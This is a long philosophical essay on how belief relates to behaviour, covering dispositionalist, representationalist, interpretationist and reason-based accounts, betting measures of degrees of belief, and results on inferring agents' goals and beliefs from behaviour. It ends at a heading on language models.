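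Belief is connected with action because outward behaviour is part of the stereotype of a belief, but no single disposition is necessary. Joe may know he has beer but be so stingy that he tells a thirsty guest he has none. We can excuse this, because we can infer little from it about what Joe will do once the guest has gone home. If he said the same thing without lying, misunderstanding the question or being under pressure, we would conclude that he didn't know about the beer. Galen Strawson's weather watchers, creatures whose beliefs never affect their behaviour, also count as believers, because they have the right thoughts and feelings and their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour.

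One worry is that a theory with enough excuses can fit anything. Schwitzgebel, like other dispositionalists, replies that useful generalisations often hold only when other things are equal. He adds in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that we should reject an excuse if accepting it would make the generalisation useless. Schwitzgebel isn't troubled by Chisholm's objection that such excuses mention other beliefs and desires, because he isn't trying to define belief in non-mental terms. But in a discussion that follows *Two-Layer Metaphysics* (2024), he admits he feels the pull of the criticism that all this is "too hand-wavy".

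### Records used in reasoning

Representationalists think that belief depends on what is inside the believer. According to Jerry Fodor, the best known of them, Nora believes that it will rain because she has a representation with that content and uses it in a certain way. He took this representation to be a sentence in an inner language of thought. If she used the same sentence in another way, she would be wishing for rain rather than expecting it. Philosophers often picture the mind as having a "belief box" and a "desire box" that can hold the same sentences, which makes it easy to see how Nora can believe exactly what a farmer hopes.

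Belief has a necessary connection with action, because a representation that Nora couldn't use in drawing conclusions or making plans wouldn't be a belief. She may still have the belief without the usual behaviour if nothing brings the record to mind or if she has unusual desires. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, imagines a more extreme case. Scientists find the inner sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's belief box, yet if asked she would guess three feet at most, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her it was six. It seems wrong to say that Andi believes what the sentence says. A representationalist can agree, since the sentence doesn't guide her reasoning or planning. But then whether Andi believes it depends partly on how she is disposed to reason, as a dispositionalist would expect.

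Critics also object that people seem to have far more beliefs than they could store. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who defended representationalism against Schwitzgebel in 2018, reply that people store some of these beliefs and infer the others when they need them. Inferring something usually takes longer than retrieving it, so people should be quicker to agree that there are eight planets than that there are fewer than 127.

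Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also asks which representations lead to any particular action. Suppose Joe gets up to fetch a beer. He may have retrieved "there's beer in the fridge", "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge" or "there's Dan's favourite beer in the kitchen". If the possible representations differ in nine independent details, each with ten possible values, there are a billion of them. According to Schwitzgebel (2019), representationalists of Fodor's kind are committed to saying that Joe acted on some specific set. They can correctly reply that there may be a fact about this even if nobody knows it. But when the candidates are very similar, which of them Joe used may make no difference to anything he does or feels, and then it is hard to see what the fact would explain.

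### Evidence from psychology

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main objection to dispositionalism is that it can't explain psychologists' findings about belief. Some of their evidence comes from card sorting. People asked to pile up the spades and clubs work faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pile up the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles contain the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum attribute this to the two negations in the second group's belief about the task. When these people see a spade, they first have to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist can say that the two groups have different dispositions but can't explain why they differ.

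They also discuss an experiment that Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. Participants spent time on a boring task, turning knobs. The experimenters then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the people waiting outside that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but people who had lied for $1 felt uncomfortable, and escaped the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Nobody would have predicted this from the stereotype for believing that a task is boring.

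Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also argue that a disposition to act leads to action only when some mental event triggers it, such as the activation of a representation, just as a fragile glass breaks only when something strikes it. If representations cause the action, they see little reason to say that belief is anything else. They add that representations, unlike dispositions, are clearly the sort of thing that can be true. But a pattern in the brain needs content to be true, and representationalists also have to explain what gives it that content, which may require describing how the pattern guides action.

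Schwitzgebel answers by distinguishing the question of what makes it correct to say that someone believes something from the question of how that person's mind brings this about. To be an extravert, for example, is to tend to act and react in certain ways, and psychologists can accept this while looking for what in the brain explains it. Similarly, stored representations may be what gives people the dispositions of a believer. Schwitzgebel says that he and Mandelbaum now agree that this partly reconciles their views.

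His answer deals well with the card-sorting experiment, which shows how human minds handle negation. A creature that was equally quick at both tasks could still have beliefs about which cards to pick up. His answer is less satisfying if most of the interesting laws about belief turn out to be about stored records. Chemists define gold by its atomic number rather than its colour and softness because the atomic number explains so much else, and psychologists might have the same reason to define belief by its records. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, concedes that if Mandelbaum were completely right about how the mind works, the scientific reasons for adopting Mandelbaum's view of belief would be stronger. He is betting that the mind is far more complicated than the idea of stored sentences suggests.

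### Making sense of the whole pattern

Donald Davidson asked how someone could understand a speaker of a completely unknown language. If the speaker says the same few words whenever it rains, an interpreter may conclude that the words mean "it's raining", but only by assuming that he usually believes it is raining when it is. She has to work out his meaning and his beliefs together, assuming that he is mostly right and reasonably consistent. Davidson thought that what a fully informed interpreter could learn in this way is all there is to what the speaker means and believes.

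Daniel Dennett extended a similar idea to animals and machines. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its program, but she can predict many of its moves by supposing it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He held that anything really has beliefs if we can reliably predict a wide enough range of its behaviour this way.

On this kind of account, belief is necessarily connected with conduct because a person's beliefs are the ones that make sense of her conduct. But they have to make sense of it as a whole, so she can hold a particular belief without behaving as people with that belief usually do. Suppose Leo tells everyone that it will stay dry and leaves his umbrella at home. If he has also ordered a tarpaulin for the scenery, the best interpretation is that he expects rain and wants to sell tickets.

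Many people find it hard to accept that what Leo believes could depend on how someone might interpret him, especially as two interpretations may fit his behaviour equally well. Dennett replied that the patterns in people's behaviour exist whether or not anyone notices them. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. This comparison is helpful when two interpretations differ only in how much they attribute to what a speaker means and how much to what he believes. If one interpreter says that Tom expects rain and likes getting wet, while another says that he expects sunshine, the comparison is less helpful, because most people would think that at least one of them is wrong.

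### Acting in the light of what one believes

In 2009, Hunter held a dispositional view much like Stalnaker's, but he has since argued that to believe something is to be in a position to act, think and feel in the light of it. Being in such a position is closer to an ability than a disposition. Someone who can play the piano may have no tendency to play, even when a piano is in the room and nothing is stopping her.

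Nora and her three neighbours could all have an ability of this kind. In light of the coming rain, Nora takes her umbrella, Tom leaves his behind, and Leo decides to lie. Someone who couldn't take the rain into account in anything she did, thought or felt wouldn't believe that it was coming. So someone who has a belief without its usual behaviour has an ability that she isn't using or, like the paralysed woman, can use only in thought and feeling.

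One objection is that only someone who believes that it will rain can act in the light of its raining, so the account explains belief in terms of itself. Hunter can accept this if he isn't trying to define belief in other terms, and the account still describes how beliefs, reasons and actions fit together. Another objection is that a scientist can act in the light of a hypothesis that she doesn't believe. But presumably she takes into account only that the hypothesis might be true or is worth testing, and she does believe that.

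Hacker also emphasises reasons, but he doubts that belief falls under any general category that would help us understand it. He denies that it is a feeling, an act, a disposition or a state of mind, such as being cheerful or anxious. He thinks we should instead describe how people use the verb "believe", for instance to say where they stand on a question. This avoids forcing belief into a category that doesn't fit it. However, people developed these uses for talking about one another and about animals, so describing them may not tell us what to say about aliens or machines. Hacker's defenders could reply that if our use of the word doesn't settle such a case, there may be nothing more to discover.

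### Juliet

Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, a white American philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence. She is convinced that all races are equally intelligent, and argues for this sincerely and often. But when she looks round her class on the first day of term, the black students never look bright to her. She is more surprised when a black student says something insightful than when a white student does, and this affects her grading. When she helps to choose an office manager, she needs more evidence of intelligence from black applicants than from white ones. She may know all this about herself and be trying to change.

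Philosophers disagree about what people like Juliet believe:

- Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that she believes the races are equal. Gendler thinks that beliefs respond to evidence, and she calls automatic reactions like Juliet's "aliefs". Schwitzgebel objects that habits respond to evidence too. Someone who starts parking in a new place soon walks towards it without thinking.
- Hunter's 2009 paper suggests that she believes the opposite, and that people can have beliefs they themselves judge to be false. Schwitzgebel replies that someone who judges a belief to be false already lacks part of what it takes to hold it.
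- Darrell Rowbottom's view is that such people's beliefs shift with their circumstances. It is then unclear what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race at all.
- Brie Gertler's view seems to be that they believe both things. Schwitzgebel finds this no clearer than calling a computer both reliable and unreliable.

He concludes that Juliet is in between believing and not believing that the races are equal. We can say that she believes it if we want to know which side she will take in a debate, but a black student advising another about whether to take her class can fairly say that she doesn't. A more careful answer would describe how she is disposed to act, feel and think, just as one might give a man's height instead of saying whether he is tall. A number for her degree of belief wouldn't capture this, because she isn't unsure. She is completely confident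 when she argues for equality, even though her reactions conflict with what she says.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that Juliet has both beliefs and stores them separately. She retrieves the egalitarian one when she speaks or plans, while the racist one affects her less deliberate behaviour. People do hold inconsistent beliefs in more ordinary cases. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Their account also explains more fully than Schwitzgebel's why Juliet's reactions divide as they do. But her less deliberate reactions might instead come from associations that don't amount to a belief.

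An interpretationist can say that no set of beliefs makes good sense of everything Juliet does, so there is no complete answer to what she believes. On Hunter's later account, she seems to believe in equality, since she can act in the light of it, as when she makes herself reread a black student's essay more generously. Whether she also believes the opposite would depend on whether she gives black students low grades in the light of their supposed inferiority or merely out of habit.

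Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, describe in-between belief as the advantage Schwitzgebel claims for his account over representationalism. They reject his account, and Juliet's case seems to give it little support. Schwitzgebel points out that a stored representation may function only partly as a belief, and that someone's behaviour may only partly fit an interpretation. So the other accounts can also allow that Juliet is in between.

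### Rudolfo

Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, has no such conflicts. In Schwitzgebel's fullest version of the story, Rudolfo also has all the conscious experiences one would expect. He tells clients that taxes are due on 15 April, feels anxious when one of them may miss the deadline, and concludes that a client who filed on 1 April didn't miss it. Schwitzgebel argues that if we can know Rudolfo believes taxes are due on 15 April without examining his insides, having the right dispositions is enough, and representationalism adds nothing. If we do need to examine them, nobody knows yet whether Rudolfo believes anything, which is hard to accept about a successful lawyer.

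A representationalist has a better answer than either of these. Rudolfo's behaviour may be excellent evidence that he has representations without guaranteeing it. We know that our neighbours have hearts because they walk and climb stairs, but having a heart isn't the same as being able to climb stairs. Similarly, it is hard to see how anyone could practise tax law without storing information about deadlines. So we can know what Rudolfo believes from his behaviour, even if the belief consists in something inside him.

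The two sides disagree more deeply about what we should say if surgeons opened Rudolfo up and found nothing like a stored representation. Schwitzgebel thinks that if someone then denied that Rudolfo had beliefs, we would need a new word, "belief\*", for what he has in common with us. He thinks the new word would be more useful than the old one, and that it probably names what we meant by "belief" all along. Interpretationists can agree without assuming that Rudolfo is conscious. Hunter could also count him as a believer, provided that he really files early because the deadline is approaching.

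### Block's machine

In 1981 Ned Block described a machine that takes turns typing with a judge for an hour. Its programmers have written down every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with the same three lines and types the fourth, and it continues this way until the hour is up. Its replies are as sensible as the programmers could make them, but Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence of its own, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it is produced.

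Nobody could build such a machine. If the judge could choose from just 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, the table would need to cover 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ sequences of remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if believing something were just having the right dispositions to speak, the machine would have beliefs in any universe large enough to hold it.

Suppose the machine types that taxes are due on 15 April and answers every further question about them correctly. Representationalists can deny that it believes this, because the machine never combines the sentence with anything else to reach a conclusion, even though the sentence appears in the table an enormous number of times. Broad dispositionalists can say that the machine has only the verbal part of the stereotype, since it presumably feels no anxiety about deadlines and has no conscious thoughts. However,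 Schwitzgebel allows that a stereotype that leaves out conscious experience might be useful, and the machine would come closer to matching that.

The example is hardest for interpretationists, because the way to predict the machine's replies is to treat it as an intelligent person who knows about tax. Davidson could answer that interpreters connect a speaker's words with the things around him that cause him to say them, and that the machine has no such contact with taxes or calendars. One could also object that the machine has no replies once the hour is over. But if a larger table controlled a robot with cameras for eighty years, an interpretationist would have to accept that the robot has beliefs or admit that whether it has them depends on its inner workings.

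On Hunter's account, the machine has no beliefs if it never does anything in the light of anything. That seems right, since it only matches lines of text. But we know this because Block tells us how the machine works. Its replies alone would have suggested that it had reasons for them.

Suppose the surgeons find such a table inside Rudolfo. By stipulation he still has all the right dispositions, including the thoughts and feelings, so broad dispositionalists have to say that he still has beliefs. Many people who were happy to call him a believer would now hesitate. They may doubt that a table could produce real thoughts and feelings. But they may also have assumed that something in Rudolfo was working out what to say. If so, their first reaction gives less support to the view that his insides don't matter.

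### What behaviour can settle

The accounts differ over what we would know if we had complete knowledge of a person's outward behaviour, including what she would do in circumstances that never arise:

| Account | What her behaviour would give us | What might still be open |
|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | strong evidence of what she believes | which representations she stores and how she uses them |
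| Broad dispositionalism | part of what her believing consists in | how she is disposed to feel and think |
| Interpretationism | what she believes, so far as there is an answer | at most, how her words are connected with things around her |
| Reason-based accounts | strong evidence of what she believes | whether she acts for the reasons she seems to act for |

Outward behaviour comes close to settling what someone believes only under interpretationism. For Schwitzgebel, the question about Juliet is settled once we know how she is disposed to feel and think as well as act. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would still want to know what she has stored, and where.

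In practice, nobody knows all of anyone's behaviour. Nora's neighbour has seen her leave home with an umbrella on a few mornings and without one on others. Even an interpretationist would say that these observations are only evidence of what Nora believes.

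## Inferring beliefs from choices

Nora's neighbour could learn more by offering her choices than by watching her leave the house. Whether she takes an umbrella shows him at most whether she expects rain. Suppose he offers to sell her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains this afternoon, and the most she would pay for it is 40p. He may conclude that she thinks rain a little less likely than not, with a probability of 0.4. Philosophers call such a number a degree of belief. It runs from 0, for someone certain it won't rain, to 1, for someone certain it will.

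### Measuring belief by bets

Peirce had already connected the strength of a belief with what is at stake. In an 1898 lecture that Engel quotes, he called full belief a willingness to act on a proposition "in vital crises", and opinion a willingness to act on it in fairly unimportant matters. Ramsey turned the idea into a way of measuring belief in "Truth and Probability", written in 1926. He described the degree of a belief as, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it" (quoted in Elliott 2019, *Betting against the Zen Monk*).

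In one of Ramsey's examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but isn't sure, and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The further he would walk to ask, the less confident he must be. Suppose the right road is worth 10 units more to him than the wrong one, and he would accept a detour that loses him at most 2 units. Asking gains him 10 units only if he would otherwise have taken the wrong road. So he must put the chance of going wrong at 2/10, and his degree of belief that he has the right road is 0.8.

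The simplest measure of belief uses money. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a "betting interpretation", on which Nora's degree of belief in rain is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. Her prices for different tickets should not commit her to a certain loss. If she would pay 60p for a ticket on rain and 60p for one on a dry afternoon, someone can sell her both for £1.20, and she will get back exactly £1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they often use it to argue that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. But the loss directly shows only that something is wrong with her prices, and we can infer that something is wrong with her beliefs only if the prices measure them.

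There are several reasons why they may not. Nora may dislike gambling, or an extra pound may matter less to her the more she already has. The offer can also change the belief, as Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) discuss in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*. If the neighbour bets Nora £50 that she won't catch the 9.15, she will probably leave earlier and become more confident of catching it.

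Ramsey knew that money was a poor measure, so he devised a method that doesn't use it. He started with a proposition whose truth doesn't matter to the person in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose Nora prefers cake to an apple, but doesn't care whether she gets cake on heads and an apple on tails or the other way round. Then she believes to degree ½ that the coin will land heads. The neighbour can now use the coin to measure how much she wants other things. He counts the cake as 1 and the apple as 0. If she likes a certain biscuit exactly as much as a coin toss for cake or an apple, the biscuit counts as ½, and he can use further tosses to make the scale finer. He then offers her cake if it rains and an apple if it doesn't. If she finds this offer exactly as good as something worth 0.4 on the scale, her degree of belief in rain is 0.4.

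This method cleverly uses the coin to separate beliefs from desires, which affect choices only together. But it assumes that Nora would enjoy the cake as much on a wet afternoon as on a dry one. Ramsey wanted descriptions of outcomes to include everything that affects their value. If the weather affects how much she enjoys the cake, the outcome has to be "cake on a wet afternoon", and she can't get that outcome when it stays dry.

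### What Savage added

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the American statistician Leonard Savage gave the best-known general version of Ramsey's result. He described a choice in terms of states, such as rain and dry weather, and outcomes, such as sums of money. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. A ticket is an act in this sense, and so is taking an umbrella.

Savage then set out conditions on a person's preferences among acts. She must be able to rank all of them consistently. If two acts have the same outcome in dry weather, her preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. And if she prefers £3 to £2, she must prefer it in the rain as well as in the dry. With some more technical conditions, Savage proved that there is a probability function P and a utility function u such that she prefers act f to act g exactly when

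Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) > Σ P(s) × u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over all the states s. Only one probability function will do, and the utility function can vary only in its unit and its zero point, like a temperature scale.

The theorem recovers a person's beliefs and desires together from her preferences only by assuming that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which she gets it. Without that assumption, P isn't unique. Savage's conditions require her to rank sums of money in the same order in every state, but an extra pound could still be worth more to her in one state than in another.

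### The two tickets

Suppose Nora is indifferent between two tickets. One pays £3 if it rains, the other pays £2 if it stays dry, and each pays nothing otherwise. Let p be her degree of belief in rain. If a pound is worth the same to her in either weather, then 3p = 2(1 − p), so p = 0.4.

But she may need a taxi home if it rains, which would make a pound worth twice as much to her then. In that case 2 × 3p = 2(1 − p), and p = 0.25. Or there may be a fair that opens only in dry weather, which would make a pound worth twice as much to her when it's dry. Then 3p = 2 × 2(1 − p), and p = 4/7, or about 0.57. Her neighbour sees the same indifference in each case, so he can't tell whether she thinks rain is unlikely or more likely than not.

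To put it generally, suppose she is indifferent between a ticket paying a if it rains and one paying b if it doesn't, and a pound is worth k times as much to her in the rain as in the dry. Then akp = b(1 − p), which gives

p = b / (ak + b).

With a = 3 and b = 2, this is 2/(3k + 2). If k can be any positive number, p can be anything between 0 and 1.

It is natural to think that more tickets would settle the matter. To Nora, a ticket that pays x in the rain and y in the dry is worth kpx + (1 − p)y, and the three possibilities compare as follows:

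| A pound in the rain is worth | Degree of belief in rain | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| the same as in the dry | 0.4 | 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.2(2x + 3y) |
| twice as much | 0.25 | 0.5x + 0.75y = 0.25(2x + 3y) |
| half as much | 4/7 | 2x/7 + 3y/7 = (2x + 3y)/7 |

In every row, the better ticket is the one with the larger value of 2x + 3y. So Nora would make the same choice between any two tickets whichever row is true of her, and her neighbour would learn nothing more about p by watching her make further choices.

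This happens because the probability of a state and the value of an outcome in that state affect her choices only through their product. One can replace her probability function P with any other probability function Q that gives zero to the same states, and multiply the utilities in each state s by P(s)/Q(s). Every product stays the same, and so does every preference. In "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane considered someone who bets in both dollars and yen when the exchange rate will depend on which state occurs. An observer will attribute different probabilities to her depending on whether he treats a dollar or a yen as worth the same in every state, though her preferences satisfy Savage's conditions in either currency.

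Savage's theorem is still correct. Applied to Nora, it gives 0.4 because it represents her as valuing a pound the same whatever the weather. Whether her actual confidence is 0.4 depends on whether she does value it that way, and her preferences among tickets can't show that she does.

The economist Robert Aumann raised a similar difficulty in a letter to Savage in 1971. He described a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man thinks she is as likely to die as to live, but he would rather win $100 if she lives than win it on the toss of a coin, since money would mean little to him without her. An observer who assumed that the money was worth the same to him either way would wrongly infer that he thinks she is more likely to live than to die.

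We can often learn such things in other ways. Nora's neighbour may know that she has no coat and will want a taxi. He could also ask what she would choose if a fair coin decided the weather. Her degree of belief in rain would then be ½, and if she were still indifferent between £3 in the rain and £2 in the dry, a pound in the rain would be worth two thirds of a pound in the dry. But he would have to trust her answer about an impossible situation, and assume that she would value money in it as she does now. He can't work out her degree of belief from her choices among tickets alone.

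### A monk without preferences

In 2007 Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who, unlike Nora, has no preferences. He looks out over a valley and is more certain of some things he sees than of others, but he is indifferent between all outcomes, so he doesn't prefer any bet to any other. If such a monk is possible, having a degree of belief can't consist in preferring some bets to others.

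Elliott reports that many philosophers now dismiss preference-based accounts out of hand, partly because of the monk and partly because of David Christensen's argument that degrees of belief have roles besides guiding preferences. For example, someone who is 90% confident that her friend's plane has landed safely will feel less anxious than someone who is 50% confident, even if neither has anything to decide.

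Elliott thinks that this dismissal is too quick. One possible defence, modelled on Lewis's definitions, is that the monk could be 40% confident of rain because he is in the state that typically makes people with preferences willing to pay 40p for a ticket. Degrees of belief would then have a necessary connection with preferences even though he has none. That seems a reasonable account of what his confidence is, but it doesn't help anyone find out how confident he is, because his choices would be the same whatever he believed.

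### Separating goals from mistakes

AI researchers face the same problem when they try to build systems that learn what people want by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation. Such programs usually assume that people choose the best action available, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic mistakes, some of which come from false beliefs.

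Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without this assumption. They divided an agent into a reward function R and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observer has to work out both parts from the behaviour alone. If Tom leaves his umbrella at home on wet days, he may like the rain and be good at getting what he wants. He may also hate the rain and always do the opposite of what would serve him. Or he may want nothing and just be built to behave like this.

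Any reward function fits Tom's behaviour if we pair it with a suitable planner. Watching him for longer doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what he would do in every situation. This matters in practice because if a machine tried to serve Tom without knowing his reward function, then whatever it did, it could fall short by at least half the worst possible amount.

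Some absurd explanations of Tom's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be, although most people will feel that the first is much simpler and should be preferred for that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this using a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Every explanation has to generate Tom's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanations "he would do this whatever he wanted" and "in every situation, what he wants is to do exactly what he does" add almost nothing to that description.

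However simple the true account of Tom's wants may be, the perverse account, on which he wants the opposite, is almost as simple. To get it, we reverse the reward function, so that what was good is bad, and then reverse the planner, so that it picks the worst outcome instead of the best. The two changes cancel out and add only a few characters to the program.

These results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but Armstrong and Mindermann consider only languages that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign. They also argue, without claiming to prove it, that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. For example, in one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger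 for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what these people wanted would have to specify how far each offer was a mistake. The argument is plausible, but the problem of the reversed goal doesn't depend on it.

Yet people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which they couldn't have learned from behaviour alone.

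### Familiar goals in new circumstances

Suppose an observer simply makes the assumptions he needs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much he could then learn about an AI system. They made four assumptions:

- One can represent the system's choices by a causal model of the world, meaning a model of what would happen if someone changed one thing or another.
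- The system always chooses what would be best on average according to its model.
- Its model correctly predicts the effects of its choices in the environment where the observer has watched it. Bellot and colleagues call such a system grounded.
- The observer can see how good each outcome is by the system's own standard.

They count any probability that follows from the model as one of the system's beliefs, and make no claim about how the system works inside.

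Even so, the observer may not know what the system would do in a new situation. In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for five equally common types of patient. Two of the types naturally have a certain blood pressure. Both do well with treatment A, but only one does well with treatment B. The hospital wants to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that same level. Nobody has seen how the other three types would respond.

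| | Types known to do well at this blood pressure | Unknown types | Share who would do well on the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | between 0.4 and 1 |
| Treatment B | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | between 0.2 and 0.8 |

The system may believe that A would be better by as much as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, or that B would be better by as much as 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Bellot and colleagues describe two causal models that both fit everything the observer has seen. A is better in one and B is better in the other, and the observer cannot tell which model the system has.

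He can do better when the new situation resembles the old one more closely. Let s be the share of patients who naturally have the right blood pressure. Let a be the share of all patients who have it and do well on A, and b the share who have it and do well on B. Then he can be sure the system won't choose B if a − b is greater than 1 − s. In the example, a − b is 0.2 and 1 − s is 0.6, so he can't rule out B. But if 90% of patients naturally had that blood pressure, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, he could rule it out, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1.

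Watching the system in more environments narrows the range of beliefs it could have. But if the system learns that something about the patients has changed and the observer has no idea how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. Small departures from the assumptions weaken the inference only to a limited extent. If the system's probabilities can differ from the observed frequencies by up to 0.1, its preference in the medical example can run from 0.55 in favour of B to 0.88 in favour of A. The last assumption is harder to give up, because if the system cares about something other than the recorded outcome and the observer can't assume any relation between the two, he can infer nothing about what it will do in the new situation. He is then much like Nora's neighbour, who doesn't know what a pound is worth to her in the rain.

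Some beliefs cannot be inferred from behaviour even when all four assumptions hold. Suppose that 70% of the women in some group do well on a treatment. The system's behaviour is compatible with any belief about how many of the women in the group would have done well if they had been men, from none to all. So if fairness is judged by this comparison, nobody can show from the system's behaviour that it means to treat women unfairly, or that it comes close to treating them fairly.

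### New goals in familiar circumstances

A more encouraging result applies when observers can set the agent's goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always see which state it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action will lead from one state to another never changes. They assume only that the agent is competent, and not, as Savage did, that its preferences are consistent. This means that, given any goal with up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

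They prove that an observer can then estimate the chances in the environment just from what the agent would do when given various goals. The observer offers the agent a choice between two ways of succeeding. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sometimes sticks. The observer tells it either to raise its left arm and then get the door open at most five times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm and then get it open more than five times. If each push has a 60% chance of working, the probability of more than five successes is about 0.63, so a competent robot will raise its right arm. If the observer replaces five with six, the probability of exceeding that number is only about 0.38, and the robot will raise its left. From the number at which the robot switches, the observer can infer that the chance is about 0.6.

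If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, the error in the observer's estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the estimate may be wrong by 0.25 if the agent can handle goals of 11 steps, but by only about 0.08 if it can handle 101. So an agent that is good at long tasks must behave in a way that reflects accurate information about its environment. This does not follow for an agent that is competent only at getting what it wants in the next step. Richens and colleagues show that even perfect behaviour of this sort is compatible with any probabilities.

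They also trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and tried the method on them. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't strictly apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. That is good evidence that the method doesn't need perfect competence, though the environment was tiny. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the work beyond fully observed environments.

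The theorem shows that the way such an agent behaves contains information about the world, but this doesn't reveal what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses this information to plan, or what the agent knows. The method recovers the real chances, which are the agent's own estimates only if it has estimates and they are accurate. But Richens and colleagues point out that the proof also works if one assumes instead that the agent has its own model of the world and acts nearly as well as possible by that model. The observer then recovers the agent's model, whether it is true or false. In both versions the observer avoids the problem of the two tickets, because he knows what the agent is trying to do, and success counts the same however it comes about.

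The two results from 2025 are compatible because they concern different tasks. The robot pursues new goals in a world that stays the same, while the medical system pursues the same goal in a world that has changed. The second task can require more knowledge. For example, if two lamps always come on together, an agent can achieve any goal involving them without knowing which one triggers the other. Once somebody unplugs one, the agent may need to know this to achieve the same goal.

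### The lunch trucks

People usually judge both what someone wanted and what they thought from a few actions, without being able to set that person's goals or offer them tickets. Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum studied how people do this in an experiment published in 2017. Participants watched short animations of a hungry student looking for lunch on a campus where Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks might park. The campus had only two parking places, and a building could hide one of them from view. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck until he can see the Lebanese truck in the other place, then turns back and eats at the Korean one. Participants rated how much he liked each kind of food and judged what he had thought was in the other place before he could see it.

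Most people will say that the student wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation. Baker and his colleagues compared the participants' ratings with those of a computer model based on the same kind of reasoning. In the model, the student chooses an efficient route to what he wants given what he believes, and changes his beliefs when he sees a truck. The model then uses Bayes' rule, which makes an explanation more probable the better it predicts what he did.

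A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that four explanations are equally likely at the start:

| The student's favourite food and belief | Chance that he would take this route | Probability after seeing the route |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lebanese | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mexican, and he expects that truck round the corner | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| Mexican, but he doubts that it is there | 0.3 | 0.25 |

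Dividing each chance by the total, 1.2, gives the last column. Given his route, it is about 92% probable that his favourite food is Mexican, but only 67% probable that he expected to find it, since a hungry man might go and look even if he had doubts.

The model's ratings agreed closely with the participants' average ratings, and more closely for desires than for beliefs. Simpler models did worse. One of them assumed that the student already knew where all the trucks were, so it couldn't explain why he would go to look at a truck and then come back.

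The model reaches an answer because of the assumptions built into it. If it allowed that the student might be perverse, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does, his route would fit a hatred of Mexican food just as well. It also assumes that how much he likes each kind of food doesn't depend on where the truck is parked, much like the assumption that a pound is worth the same to Nora in any weather. The close fit is evidence that people make assumptions like these when they interpret one another, but not that the assumptions are true of the person they are watching. The student may, for example, have walked round the corner for exercise.

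## Inferring beliefs from what language models say and do

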